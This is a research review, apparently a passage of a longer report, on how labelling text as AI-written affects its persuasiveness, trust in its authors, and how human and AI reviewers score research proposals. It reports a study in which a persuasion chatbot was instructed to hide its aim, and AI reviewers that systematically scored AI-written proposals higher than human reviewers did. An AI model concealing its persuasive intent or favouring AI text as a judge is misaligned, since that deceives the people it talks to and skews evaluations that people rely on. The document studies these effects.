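The result held for less mathematical subjects. When people predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.21 when it was labelled as a person's. When they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, to forecast the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

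One of the later experiments is more relevant to proposals because its participants included 70 professionals in US national security. They estimated the same man's weight and gave probabilities for three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. A comparison group of 301 lay people gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, as before. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they forecast less accurately than the lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. They distrusted advice in general rather than machines in particular, and disclosing AI authorship would not cause or fix that.

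### How the two results fit together

The two papers have opposite titles but barely conflict. In the 2015 experiment, 65% of the people who had seen no predictions chose the model. The aversion appeared only after people saw the model err, and nobody in the 2019 experiments received feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the earlier paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed to show.

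People also favour their own judgement over anyone else's. To separate this from distrust of machines, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some of what looks like aversion to machines may therefore be overconfidence. A committee member who rejects an AI's plan in favour of their own might have rejected a colleague's plan too.

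People also give advice more weight when they have reason to think it is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets and found that only information suggesting the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it. A label such as "algorithm" or "AI" probably works partly in this way, so it would help or hurt depending on what people think machines are good at.

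Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people prefer AI to a human when they see AI as more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. They tested this by pooling 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies covered 93 kinds of decision, and people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection but resist it for others such as therapy and job interviews. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) notes that patients often prefer a human doctor even to an AI that is more accurate at spotting skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions depend on their own circumstances.

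The pooled results fit the theory, but they don't show what participants were thinking. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much personal treatment the task needed. The participants in the original studies didn't supply those ratings. The settings may also differ in other ways, such as how much is at stake.

The theory's predictions for proposals are mixed. Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance treats all residents alike, so the need for personal treatment looks low, and a councillor's reaction should depend mainly on whether they think a chatbot drafts laws better than people do. But a councillor might feel that a law has to suit the city, as a patient feels that a treatment has to suit them. The studies behind the theory mostly concern how people want to be treated themselves, so they don't show whether lawmakers feel the same way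 on behalf of a city.

### How large the average reluctance is

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer experiments and found a mild average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people rate advice on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of −0.21 means the AI label lowers the average rating by about 0.3 points.

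A difference of 0.21 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one case. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI's advice will be higher than a random rating of the human's 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference matters more when only the best proposals are accepted. Suppose a funder accepts every proposal above a fixed score, and 20% of human-written proposals reach it. If an AI label lowers scores by 0.21 standard deviations, only 15% of equally good proposals with that label will reach it. The table applies the same calculation to the averages that Qin and colleagues found.

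| Pooled result | Cohen's d | AI rating beats human rating | Proposals accepted with an AI label, against 20% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, both conditions hold | +0.27 | 58% | 28% |
| Zehnle and colleagues, overall average | −0.21 | 44% | 15% |
| Qin and colleagues, either condition fails | −0.50 | 36% | 9% |

The last column illustrates the size of the effects and doesn't predict any real funder's behaviour. It assumes that the label shifts every score equally and that a panel's scores would shift by as many standard deviations as consumers' ratings did.

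The overall average is also a poor guide to any particular case. Results vary so widely that the 95% prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new setting should usually fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. Zehnle and colleagues found stronger aversion in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion also weakened over time, especially in judgements of competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years. More realistic studies produced smaller effects. These findings suggest that disclosing AI authorship might hurt a proposal's reception less today than the average implies.

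The two analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues report that reactions are most negative toward robots, while Qin and colleagues report that appreciation is stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. The two teams sorted their studies differently, which may explain the conflict, but the disagreement is still a reason to be cautious about the finer distinctions in either analysis.

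### Rating advice and acting on it

People may rate a machine's advice highly and still not take it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between AI and human content. Decision makers preferred human advice, though less so when the matter felt remote from their lives. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human, but were more willing to adopt the human's.

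If the distinction holds for proposals, experiments that ask people to read and score an AI-labelled text could understate the reluctance of someone who has to approve the funding. Qin and colleagues' results also suggest this, since appreciation was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

Research on customers gives a different impression. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) analysed 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, and concluded that customers may be sceptical of such systems but value their performance. Miederer (2026) reviews this analysis together with Zehnle and colleagues' in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, and concludes that the machines' disadvantage is smaller than assumed and lies mainly in emotions and perceptions. On that account, attitudes are the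 more negative part of people's response. Both accounts could be right, because a customer who has just received a useful answer from a chatbot is in a different position from a patient deciding whether to follow a health plan.

A councillor doesn't fit neatly into either role. Their vote has real consequences, but mostly for other people. If people accept AI advice because the decision affects them little, a councillor should mind it less than a patient would. However, a councillor can lose their seat over a vote that goes wrong, so the decision also affects them personally.

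### Italian policymakers and the evidence summary

*Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with policymakers. Each participant imagined having a fixed budget and three months to develop a policy proposal. Part of the budget could pay for a summary of the scientific evidence. Participants then made eight choices between pairs of summaries that differed in who produced them, how long they took and what they cost.

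| Who produces the summary | Delivery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 weeks to 2 months | €1,000 to €4,000 |
| Generative AI alone | 1 day to 2 weeks | €250 to €2,000 |
| Generative AI, with experts reviewing the content | 1 week to 1 month | €500 to €3,000 |

Varying all three features lets researchers estimate how much more people will pay, or how much longer they will wait, to get the producer they prefer. One randomly assigned group of participants read that the AI was a standard model, and the other read that testers had validated it for this task by comparing its output with that of human experts.

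In *GenAI*, Burlacu reports results from 813 Italian policymakers. They strongly disliked summaries that AI produced alone, even after the analysis accounted for savings in time and money. But at equal cost and speed, they preferred AI with expert review to either AI or experts alone. Telling them that the AI had passed validation made them more willing to accept it. The effects varied with their attitudes to AI but not with their gender or institutional role. As of April 2026, Burlacu had published these results only as an abstract, which gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

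The most useful finding here for anyone deciding what to disclose is that these policymakers preferred AI with expert review to experts alone, so they were not simply averse to machines. They apparently cared whether somebody competent had checked the work, and a disclosure that reads only "written with AI" leaves that out.

The experiment has limits. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to spend a real budget or defend a real policy. The 813 participants were about 6% of the 13,000 people on the researchers' contact list, and people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. More importantly, participants saw only each summary's origin, cost and speed, not its contents, so the experiment can't show how much origin would matter to someone who could read the text.

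In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) varied several features of scientific evidence, including costs, political context and evaluation methods, to see which ones changed policymakers' recommendations. The size of a programme's effect, its feasibility and its fit with the context had some of the greatest influence. These results suggest that a proposal's substance would matter a lot, and a policymaker who can see that it does well on these points may be less concerned about who drafted it.

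### From forecasts to proposals

Most of this evidence is only indirectly about proposals. A forecast is a single number whose accuracy later becomes known, and people who receive only a number have little but its source to judge it by. A proposal also contains reasons that a reader can check, so experiments with forecasts may exaggerate the effect of a label on a well-argued document. Later experiments that put AI labels on policy messages and research proposals are better evidence on this point.

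The sources of advice also differ. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built their model from data on past students. An LLM that drafts a water meter ordinance was not built from comparable data on water meters. The pooled analyses appeared in 2025, so they include no studies of the models people use now. Perceptions of what AI can do may have changed since then, and under Qin and colleagues' theory such a change could turn aversion into appreciation.

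Experience could also make people trust AI advice less. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a source resembles the participants who saw the model err. If the 2015 result carries over, a reviewer who finds a false citation in a proposal will forgive it less readily if the proposal is labeled as AI-written than if it carries a colleague's name. Authors would then have a motive to hide AI use in the proposals that most need checking.

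The findings also bear on Rosário's prediction that his bill would have failed if he had revealed its origin. Suppose each councillor had a 95% chance of supporting the bill when they thought a person had written it. Lowering their opinion of it by 0.21 standard deviations would reduce that chance to about 92%, and lowering it by 0.50 would reduce it to about 87%. The bill would pass easily in either case. An average reluctance large enough to lose many applicants a competitive grant would barely affect a popular ordinance. But Rosário feared that the bill would never reach a vote, and an average effect on individuals doesn't rule that out, because a few people who control the agenda may be enough to stop a bill.

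## What an AI label does to an argument and to its author

Researchers have put AI labels on articles and messages about public policy, which, unlike bare forecasts, give reasons that readers can weigh. In most of these experiments, the label barely changed how persuasive the text was. Other experiments found that admitting to using AI clearly lowered people's opinion of the person who admitted it.

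### One message under three labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand, according to an earlier version of the paper (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025).

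Some participants read that an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had generated the message. Others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, even though 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

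| Comparison | Difference in the shift, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |

Participants also judged the message about equally accurate whoever they thought had written it, and were about equally willing to share it.

Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to labelling laws, since human writing would normally carry no label. The comparison with the human label is closer to hidden AI authorship, because a person who hides a chatbot's role usually submits the text under their own name. That comparison is compatible with a modest loss, as the interval extends to almost three points, or 30% of the message's effect. When the researchers dropped participants who hadn't believed the labels, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points and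 narrowly missed statistical significance. Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one, which may matter for councils and boards with older members.

The experiment also gave the AI label favourable conditions. The label described the model as an expert, the messages relied on evidence, and the researchers had removed the errors. They chose little-discussed topics so that participants would be open to persuasion. A chatbot's unchecked draft on a subject a committee knows well might fare worse.

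### Doubts about an article that spared its policy

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a plainer label and a more representative sample. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

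The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range, and interest in learning more about the policy by 3.2% of the range. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on general worry about misinformation.

The effect on accuracy ratings seems to have come partly from unfamiliarity. Half the participants first read a few sentences explaining what generative AI is and that news media had started to use it. The researchers expected this explanation to increase the label's effect, but it reduced it. Their estimates imply that the label lowered ratings by roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. At the time, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Far more people have used it since, so the effect may have shrunk.

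The result on support is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues measured support only once, after every participant had read an article, so there is no way to tell whether the articles changed anyone's mind about basic income. If they didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to remove. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support twice. The drop in interest is small but could still hurt a proposal, because a bill's arguments can persuade only people who choose to read it.

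### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared disclosing that a chatbot is an AI with also disclosing what it is trying to do. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade with facts and not to reveal that aim. One group received no disclosure. A second saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to conceal its goal.

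| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as negligible, and the effect of the AI label fell well within that limit. Revealing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. It also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, which the AI label alone did not.

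But the label added almost no information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that wasn't there. The experiment therefore can't show how a councillor would react on learning that a chatbot wrote what looked like a colleague's bill. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to that, because only 31% of its participants who were shown no author guessed that the author was an AI.

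The effect of disclosing intent may carry over to proposals differently, because councillors already know that a bill's sponsor wants it to pass but may not know who else does. Suppose a meter manufacturer asks a chatbot for a bill that would force the city to buy new meters, and gives the text to a friendly councillor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence suggests that learning of the manufacturer's request would make the other councillors warier than learning that a chatbot drafted the bill. A disclosure that names only the software would leave out the more important fact. The comparison isn't exact, since the study's participants learned of the intent at the same time as the order to hide it, and the order alone might have annoyed them.

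### Messages that a label does weaken

Some experiments found that AI labels make text less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health communication, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The review also covers an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. Participants' belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar experiment, by Boissin and colleagues, in which the LLM was about as persuasive either way.

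Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. This makes sense because a photograph persuades people by recording something that happened, which an AI-generated image doesn't do.

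Testimony in a proposal, such as a figure from a pilot scheme or an account of what residents said, plays the same role as a photograph. A label should therefore do more harm to a proposal that depends on claims its readers can't check than to one that depends on reasoning they can follow. The experiments on policy messages didn't test this difference, but it would help explain why labels did so little to weaken messages full of checkable facts.

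### What disclosure costs the author

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied trust in the person who used AI, rather than reactions to the text. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the work, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

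Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. The Italian policymakers, who preferred AI summaries with expert review to summaries from experts alone, were in a different situation. They were choosing a supplier and knew in advance what the AI would do, while Schilke and Reimann's participants were judging a person they had assumed did the work alone.

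According to Schilke, people who use AI lose the most trust when a third party reveals it, for example after running a detector, and less when they disclose it themselves. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) concludes that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is.

Trust is only one part of an author's standing. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested judgements of competence and motivation in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Those who use AI at work expect others to think less of them for it, and they are right. The researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three experiments:

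- 497 people said how others would see them if they used either an AI tool or a dashboard. They expected to look lazier, less diligent and less competent with the AI.
- 1,203 people rated employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They gave the employees with AI help the worst ratings.
- 1,746 people took part in a hiring experiment with real incentives. Participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did.

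Reif and colleagues explain the penalty as a problem of credit. A good result is normally evidence that a person is able and worked hard. AI reduces the need for both, so the same result is weaker evidence of either, and part of the penalty is therefore reasonable.

Yet help from a colleague also makes it unclear who deserves credit. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, notes that people judge AI users more harshly than those who turn to a colleague or to other software. Observers may assume that a chatbot does more of the work than a colleague would, and may also simply disapprove of using AI.

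### Why people disapprove

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), explains the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. It proposes that people first notice that using AI is unusual for the job, which prompts them to ask whether the person who used it is committed to the work and whether the result reflects that person's own judgement.

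The researchers tested this with 94 people, who imagined working in a warehouse where the managing director had just dismissed a colleague. All of them read the same dismissal letter. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those who saw the use of ChatGPT, 15% lower than the 2.81 among the others (Cohen's d = 0.46). People who learned about ChatGPT also rated the director's practices as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic.

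The ratings fit the theory, but the order of the steps is uncertain. Schilke and Reimann measured all three perceptions without changing any of them separately, and they acknowledge that the links are only correlations. If the theory is right, the penalty should fade as AI use becomes ordinary, because nothing would then prompt the later doubts.

A dismissal letter is also a poor proxy for a bill, because its recipient has reason to want care and sincerity, which people don't expect from an ordinance on water meters. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticised using AI far less for practical tasks, such as writing code, than for social ones.

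*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to proposals, because its 18 texts included a political campaign speech and a report on the effects of a new policy. The researchers asked 261 Japanese readers to rate each text's author, then to rate the author again after being told what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts. The larger the percentage readers were told, the more their ratings of the author's trustworthiness and competence fell.

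When readers explained a lower rating, they most often cited the author's credibility and expertise. One said it was unclear whether the author had checked the AI's specialised information, which is a sensible worry when readers have to take the author's word for it. Others objected to laziness, or felt that even skilful writing was no longer heartfelt once they knew about the AI. Readers were most tolerant when the AI had contributed less than half and seemed only to have assisted. The experiment probably overstates how much a disclosure on the first page would lower ratings, because readers learned of the AI only after they had formed an opinion of the author, as they would if hidden AI use came to light.

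The penalty also depends on the reader and the work. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif and colleagues found no penalty when a job consisted of digital tasks that clearly suited AI, and frequent AI users were less likely to think other users lazy. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 readers with relevant training, all of whom had used LLMs. Telling them how much an LLM had contributed didn't lower their ratings. When they saw three labelled versions of an abstract side by side, they strongly preferred the one that a person had written and an LLM had edited. But they rated abstracts and research, and might have been harder on a named author.

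Age doesn't predict the reaction consistently. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and younger participants reacted more strongly. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, it was older people who objected.

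### How an argument can survive a label that harms its author

Readers can accept an argument and still think less of the person who submitted it, because they judge the two on different evidence. The reasons for a policy are in the text, and an AI label doesn't change them. But readers have to infer the author's skill, effort and sincerity from the text, and the label weakens that inference.

Suppose a grant panel scores the plan and the applicant separately out of ten, and the plan counts for 70% of the total. A proposal that scores 8 on both gets a total of 8. If the applicant discloses that AI wrote the proposal, the panel may still give the plan 8 but lower the applicant's score to 6.5, a fall of 19%, similar to the losses of trust that Ober reports. The total is then 7.55. If the cutoff is 7.8, the panel rejects the proposal even though it scored the plan the same.

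Disclosing AI authorship will probably hurt a grant applicant more than a legislator, because only the applicant would have to carry out the plan. But it may still hurt the legislator later, when they need colleagues' trust for the next bill.

This account combines separate experiments, none of which measured both how much a named person's argument persuaded readers and what they thought of that person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest by asking about the campaign behind their chatbot, and the AI label hurt neither the campaign nor its message. This result would follow if the harm comes from learning something new about how the author worked, because their participants already knew.

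### When silence pays

An author who has used AI can disclose it or stay silent. Let p be the chance of approval if the author says nothing, d the amount by which disclosure lowers that chance, and V the value of approval to the author. Disclosing is then worth (p − d)V on average. If silence leads to exposure with probability q, and exposure costs S, staying silent is worth pV − qS. Silence is the better choice when

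dV > qS

If disclosure lowers the chance of approval by ten percentage points and one silent author in twenty gets caught, then d is 0.10, q is 0.05, and S must be more than twice V to deter silence. For a grant worth €100,000 to the applicant, exposure would have to cost more than €200,000. Taking the grant back costs the applicant only €100,000, so that threat alone would not deter silence unless the chance of exposure were above 10%. The table gives the cost that exposure must exceed, as a multiple of V.

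| Drop in the chance of approval | 1% chance of exposure | 5% chance of exposure | 20% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 points | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20 points | 20 | 4 | 1 |

A drop of ten percentage points is plausible in a competition. If a funder accepts 20% of proposals, the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found would mean a drop of about five points, and the stronger aversion that Qin and colleagues found for unsuitable tasks would mean about eleven. Rosário thought that disclosure would have kept his bill from a vote, which puts d close to 1. A 5% risk of exposure would have deterred someone with that belief only if the harm from exposure were about 20 times the value of the law.

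The same reasoning weakens the argument that authors should disclose AI authorship because being found out is worse. Suppose an author loses twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure. Disclosure always brings the smaller loss, but silence brings the larger one only if somebody finds out, so silence preserves more trust on average when the chance of exposure is below one half.

The calculation treats each proposal separately, which understates the risk for frequent applicants. Someone who hides AI use in 20 proposals, each with an independent 5% risk of exposure, has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. If the first exposure makes people doubt the other 19 proposals, S is far larger than the loss of one grant. The formula also ignores conscience. A person who dislikes misleading a panel is worse off for staying silent even if nobody finds out.

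An author's choice to disclose AI use depends on the penalty they expect, whether or not it is real. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* examines why professionals conceal their use of AI. The strongest predictors of concealment were anxiety about disclosing and fear of seeming less competent, and the study interprets silence more as self-protection than as a wish to mislead. These are associations, so hiding AI use may have caused some of the anxiety. *Why Hide AI Use?* makes a similar case about marketing staff, whose managers and clients judge their work by taste as much as by results.

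Authors who disclose AI use are also at a disadvantage to those who don't. In a hypothetical round, 100 equally good applications compete for 20 grants. Fifty applicants used AI, and 25 of them say so. If disclosure halves their chance from 20% to 10%, they win 2.5 grants on average instead of 5. The other 75 applicants, including the 25 who used AI silently, share the remaining 17.5 grants, so their chance rises to about 23%. Schilke and Reimann warn of this unfairness and recommend that anyone who makes disclosure mandatory also enforce it strictly.

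Enforcement raises q and S, but an institution can also lower d. A funder could collect statements of AI use and withhold them from the reviewers who score the plan, just as it withholds names in blind review. Disclosure would then carry no penalty for the applicant at that stage. But reviewers would also lose any information the statement could give them about claims they can't check.

The content of a disclosure matters too, though the evidence is thin. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. It found that not every disclosure reduces trust, and about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

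### Why silence doesn't give authors away

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding unfavorable information by staying silent should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate 1981 papers, mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. A seller with excellent goods will prove their quality. Buyers then assume that silent sellers' goods are worse than average, which gives the best of the silent sellers a reason to speak up as well. This process, which economists call unraveling, repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking.

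To apply the argument to AI authorship, suppose five applicants submit proposals in which AI wrote 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text, and the panel prefers less AI. If all five are silent, the panel assumes the average, 50%, for each. The applicants at 0% and 25% do better by revealing their true shares. The average among the silent is now 75%, so the applicant at 50% discloses too. That raises the average to 87.5%, and the applicant at 75% follows. Only the applicant with the fully AI-written proposal is still silent, so the panel can infer that share too, without any rule or penalty requiring disclosure.

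Unraveling requires that people can prove what they disclose. A seller can let a buyer weigh a sack of grain, but an applicant who wrote every word has no comparable way to show that no chatbot helped. Applicants also have a reason to claim they used no AI, whether or not it's true, since some of Nakano and colleagues' readers thought more highly of an author when told that AI had written 0% of the text. If an applicant whose proposal is entirely AI-written makes the same claim as one who used no AI, the panel learns nothing from either, and unraveling never starts.

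Readers must also treat silence as bad news, which requires them to know that the author has something to reveal. In 2023 Rosário's colleagues had no reason to wonder whether he did. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the people who saw a message with no author named thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Readers who do suspect an AI can also be wrong. Akpinar and colleagues asked some of their readers to guess how each abstract was written, and the readers suspected an LLM in 18 of 32 cases where a person had written the abstract alone. A panel that punished silence based on such guesses would punish many people who had nothing to disclose.

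Another assumption is that everyone agrees on which disclosures are favorable. That holds for grain, because all buyers want better quality, but the choices of the Italian policymakers and the readers of abstracts show that decision makers don't all want less AI. An applicant who doesn't know the panel's preference can't tell whether a disclosure will help, and the panel can't tell whether a silent applicant is hiding a weakness or being cautious.

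Unraveling is more likely to work for the checks behind a proposal than for its authorship. Applicants can't prove that they wrote a sentence themselves, but they can cite the source of a figure, and a reviewer can look it up. Reviewers all prefer figures with sources. If careful applicants supply them, a panel can reasonably assume that nobody checked an unsourced 30-day deadline, whether a person or a chatbot came up with it.

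## How evaluators judge research proposals when authorship is hidden

When reviewers don't know who or what wrote a proposal, they can't penalise the author for using AI, so their scores more closely reflect the proposal itself. In blind comparisons, human reviewers have mostly scored AI-written and human-written work about the same, while AI reviewers tend to prefer AI-written work.

### Eight projects in physics and astronomy

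*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared plans for eight real research projects, on subjects such as galaxies and gravitational waves. An expert gave each project a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan without AI. Students from neighbouring fields gave the same material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek with a fixed prompt and kept each model's first answer. There were 32 proposals in total, eight by people and 24 by AI.

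All 32 plans followed one template, with a method of up to five steps in under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans so that errors wouldn't reveal their authorship. The AI supplied the methods and the timetable, but a person supplied the idea behind every project, so the comparison tests only planning and drafting.

Four academics scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Two newer AI models did the same.

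| Who wrote the proposal | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| An AI (average of three models) | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals almost identical average scores, but eight human-written proposals are too few to establish that the two kinds are equally good. Scores varied so much between projects that a 95% confidence interval for the human-written average alone would run from about 3.0 to 4.0. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another.

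The averages hide large differences between projects. The human panel preferred the human plan for five of the eight projects, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak, such as the gravitational waves plan, which scored 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a low human score automatically makes the AI's lead larger. Still, the result of a comparison like this depends on how much effort the human authors put in.

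The reviewers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each proposal, but they had to guess before scoring it. They guessed correctly for 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean" or had round-number timelines, and a person when it cited papers by author and year or used jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". One reviewer guessed AI only because they had "already selected two humans".

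Reviewers guessed authorship before scoring, so suspicion could have lowered the AI proposals' scores. If it did, reviewers who had never thought about authorship would have preferred the AI proposals. Liu and colleagues tested scoring first only with an AI reviewer, where it made no real difference, so its effect on the human panel is unknown.

The four human reviewers also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the study was about. The AI models dated from mid-2025 and had one attempt at each plan. Models have improved greatly since then, and a real applicant would revise the draft, so the tie probably understates how well an AI proposal can do today when its authorship is hidden.

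### Proposals that people wrote with AI

In most real cases, a person works on the text with the AI. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had 35 student teams write one-page research proposals on language technology. Eighteen teams worked with AI, and 17 had only human collaborators. Each team revised its proposal a week later, which gave 70 proposals in all.

Human reviewers gave both groups the same average, 3.605 out of 5, across six ratings. On overall quality, the AI teams scored 0.04 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. A week of revision raised overall quality by more, 0.18 points. The comparison's main weakness is that the two groups worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases. If the AI teams got harder questions, they could have a real advantage that the scores don't show.

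In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues randomly gave researchers either an AI-generated or a human-written abstract to edit for an imaginary conference, and rewarded them for getting it accepted. Reviewers then voted to accept or reject each abstract without knowing who had edited it or whether AI had written the original. Their decisions didn't depend on whether the original was AI-generated or human-written.

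### AI evaluators' preference for AI text

Both AI reviewers in Liu and colleagues' experiment scored AI-written proposals about 0.9 points higher than human-written ones. This is a very large gap, since the standard deviation among the human-written proposals was only 0.5 or 0.6 points. The gap was more than a point for clarity and resource planning, and 0.6 to 0.8 points for methods and feasibility.

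The preference held in two further checks. An OpenAI model that scored every proposal before guessing its origin favoured the AI proposals by a full point, and a smaller Claude model favoured them by half a point. Claude and ChatGPT both gave their highest marks to ChatGPT's proposals, so the preference wasn't a case of each model favouring its own model family. The two main AI reviewers also correctly identified the origin of all 32 proposals, although Liu and colleagues warn that such a small set doesn't prove they could do this reliably elsewhere.

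Chen and colleagues found a weaker preference in GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Its instructions didn't mention AI authorship, yet it scored the AI teams' proposals 0.13 points higher on average, while human reviewers saw no difference. It gave 94% of the AI teams' proposals at least 4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 76% of the other teams' proposals. GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers disagreed most about how widely an idea would apply: GPT-4.1 scored the AI teams 0.35 points higher than the other teams, and the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. There were 70 proposals, but half were revisions of the other half, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests.

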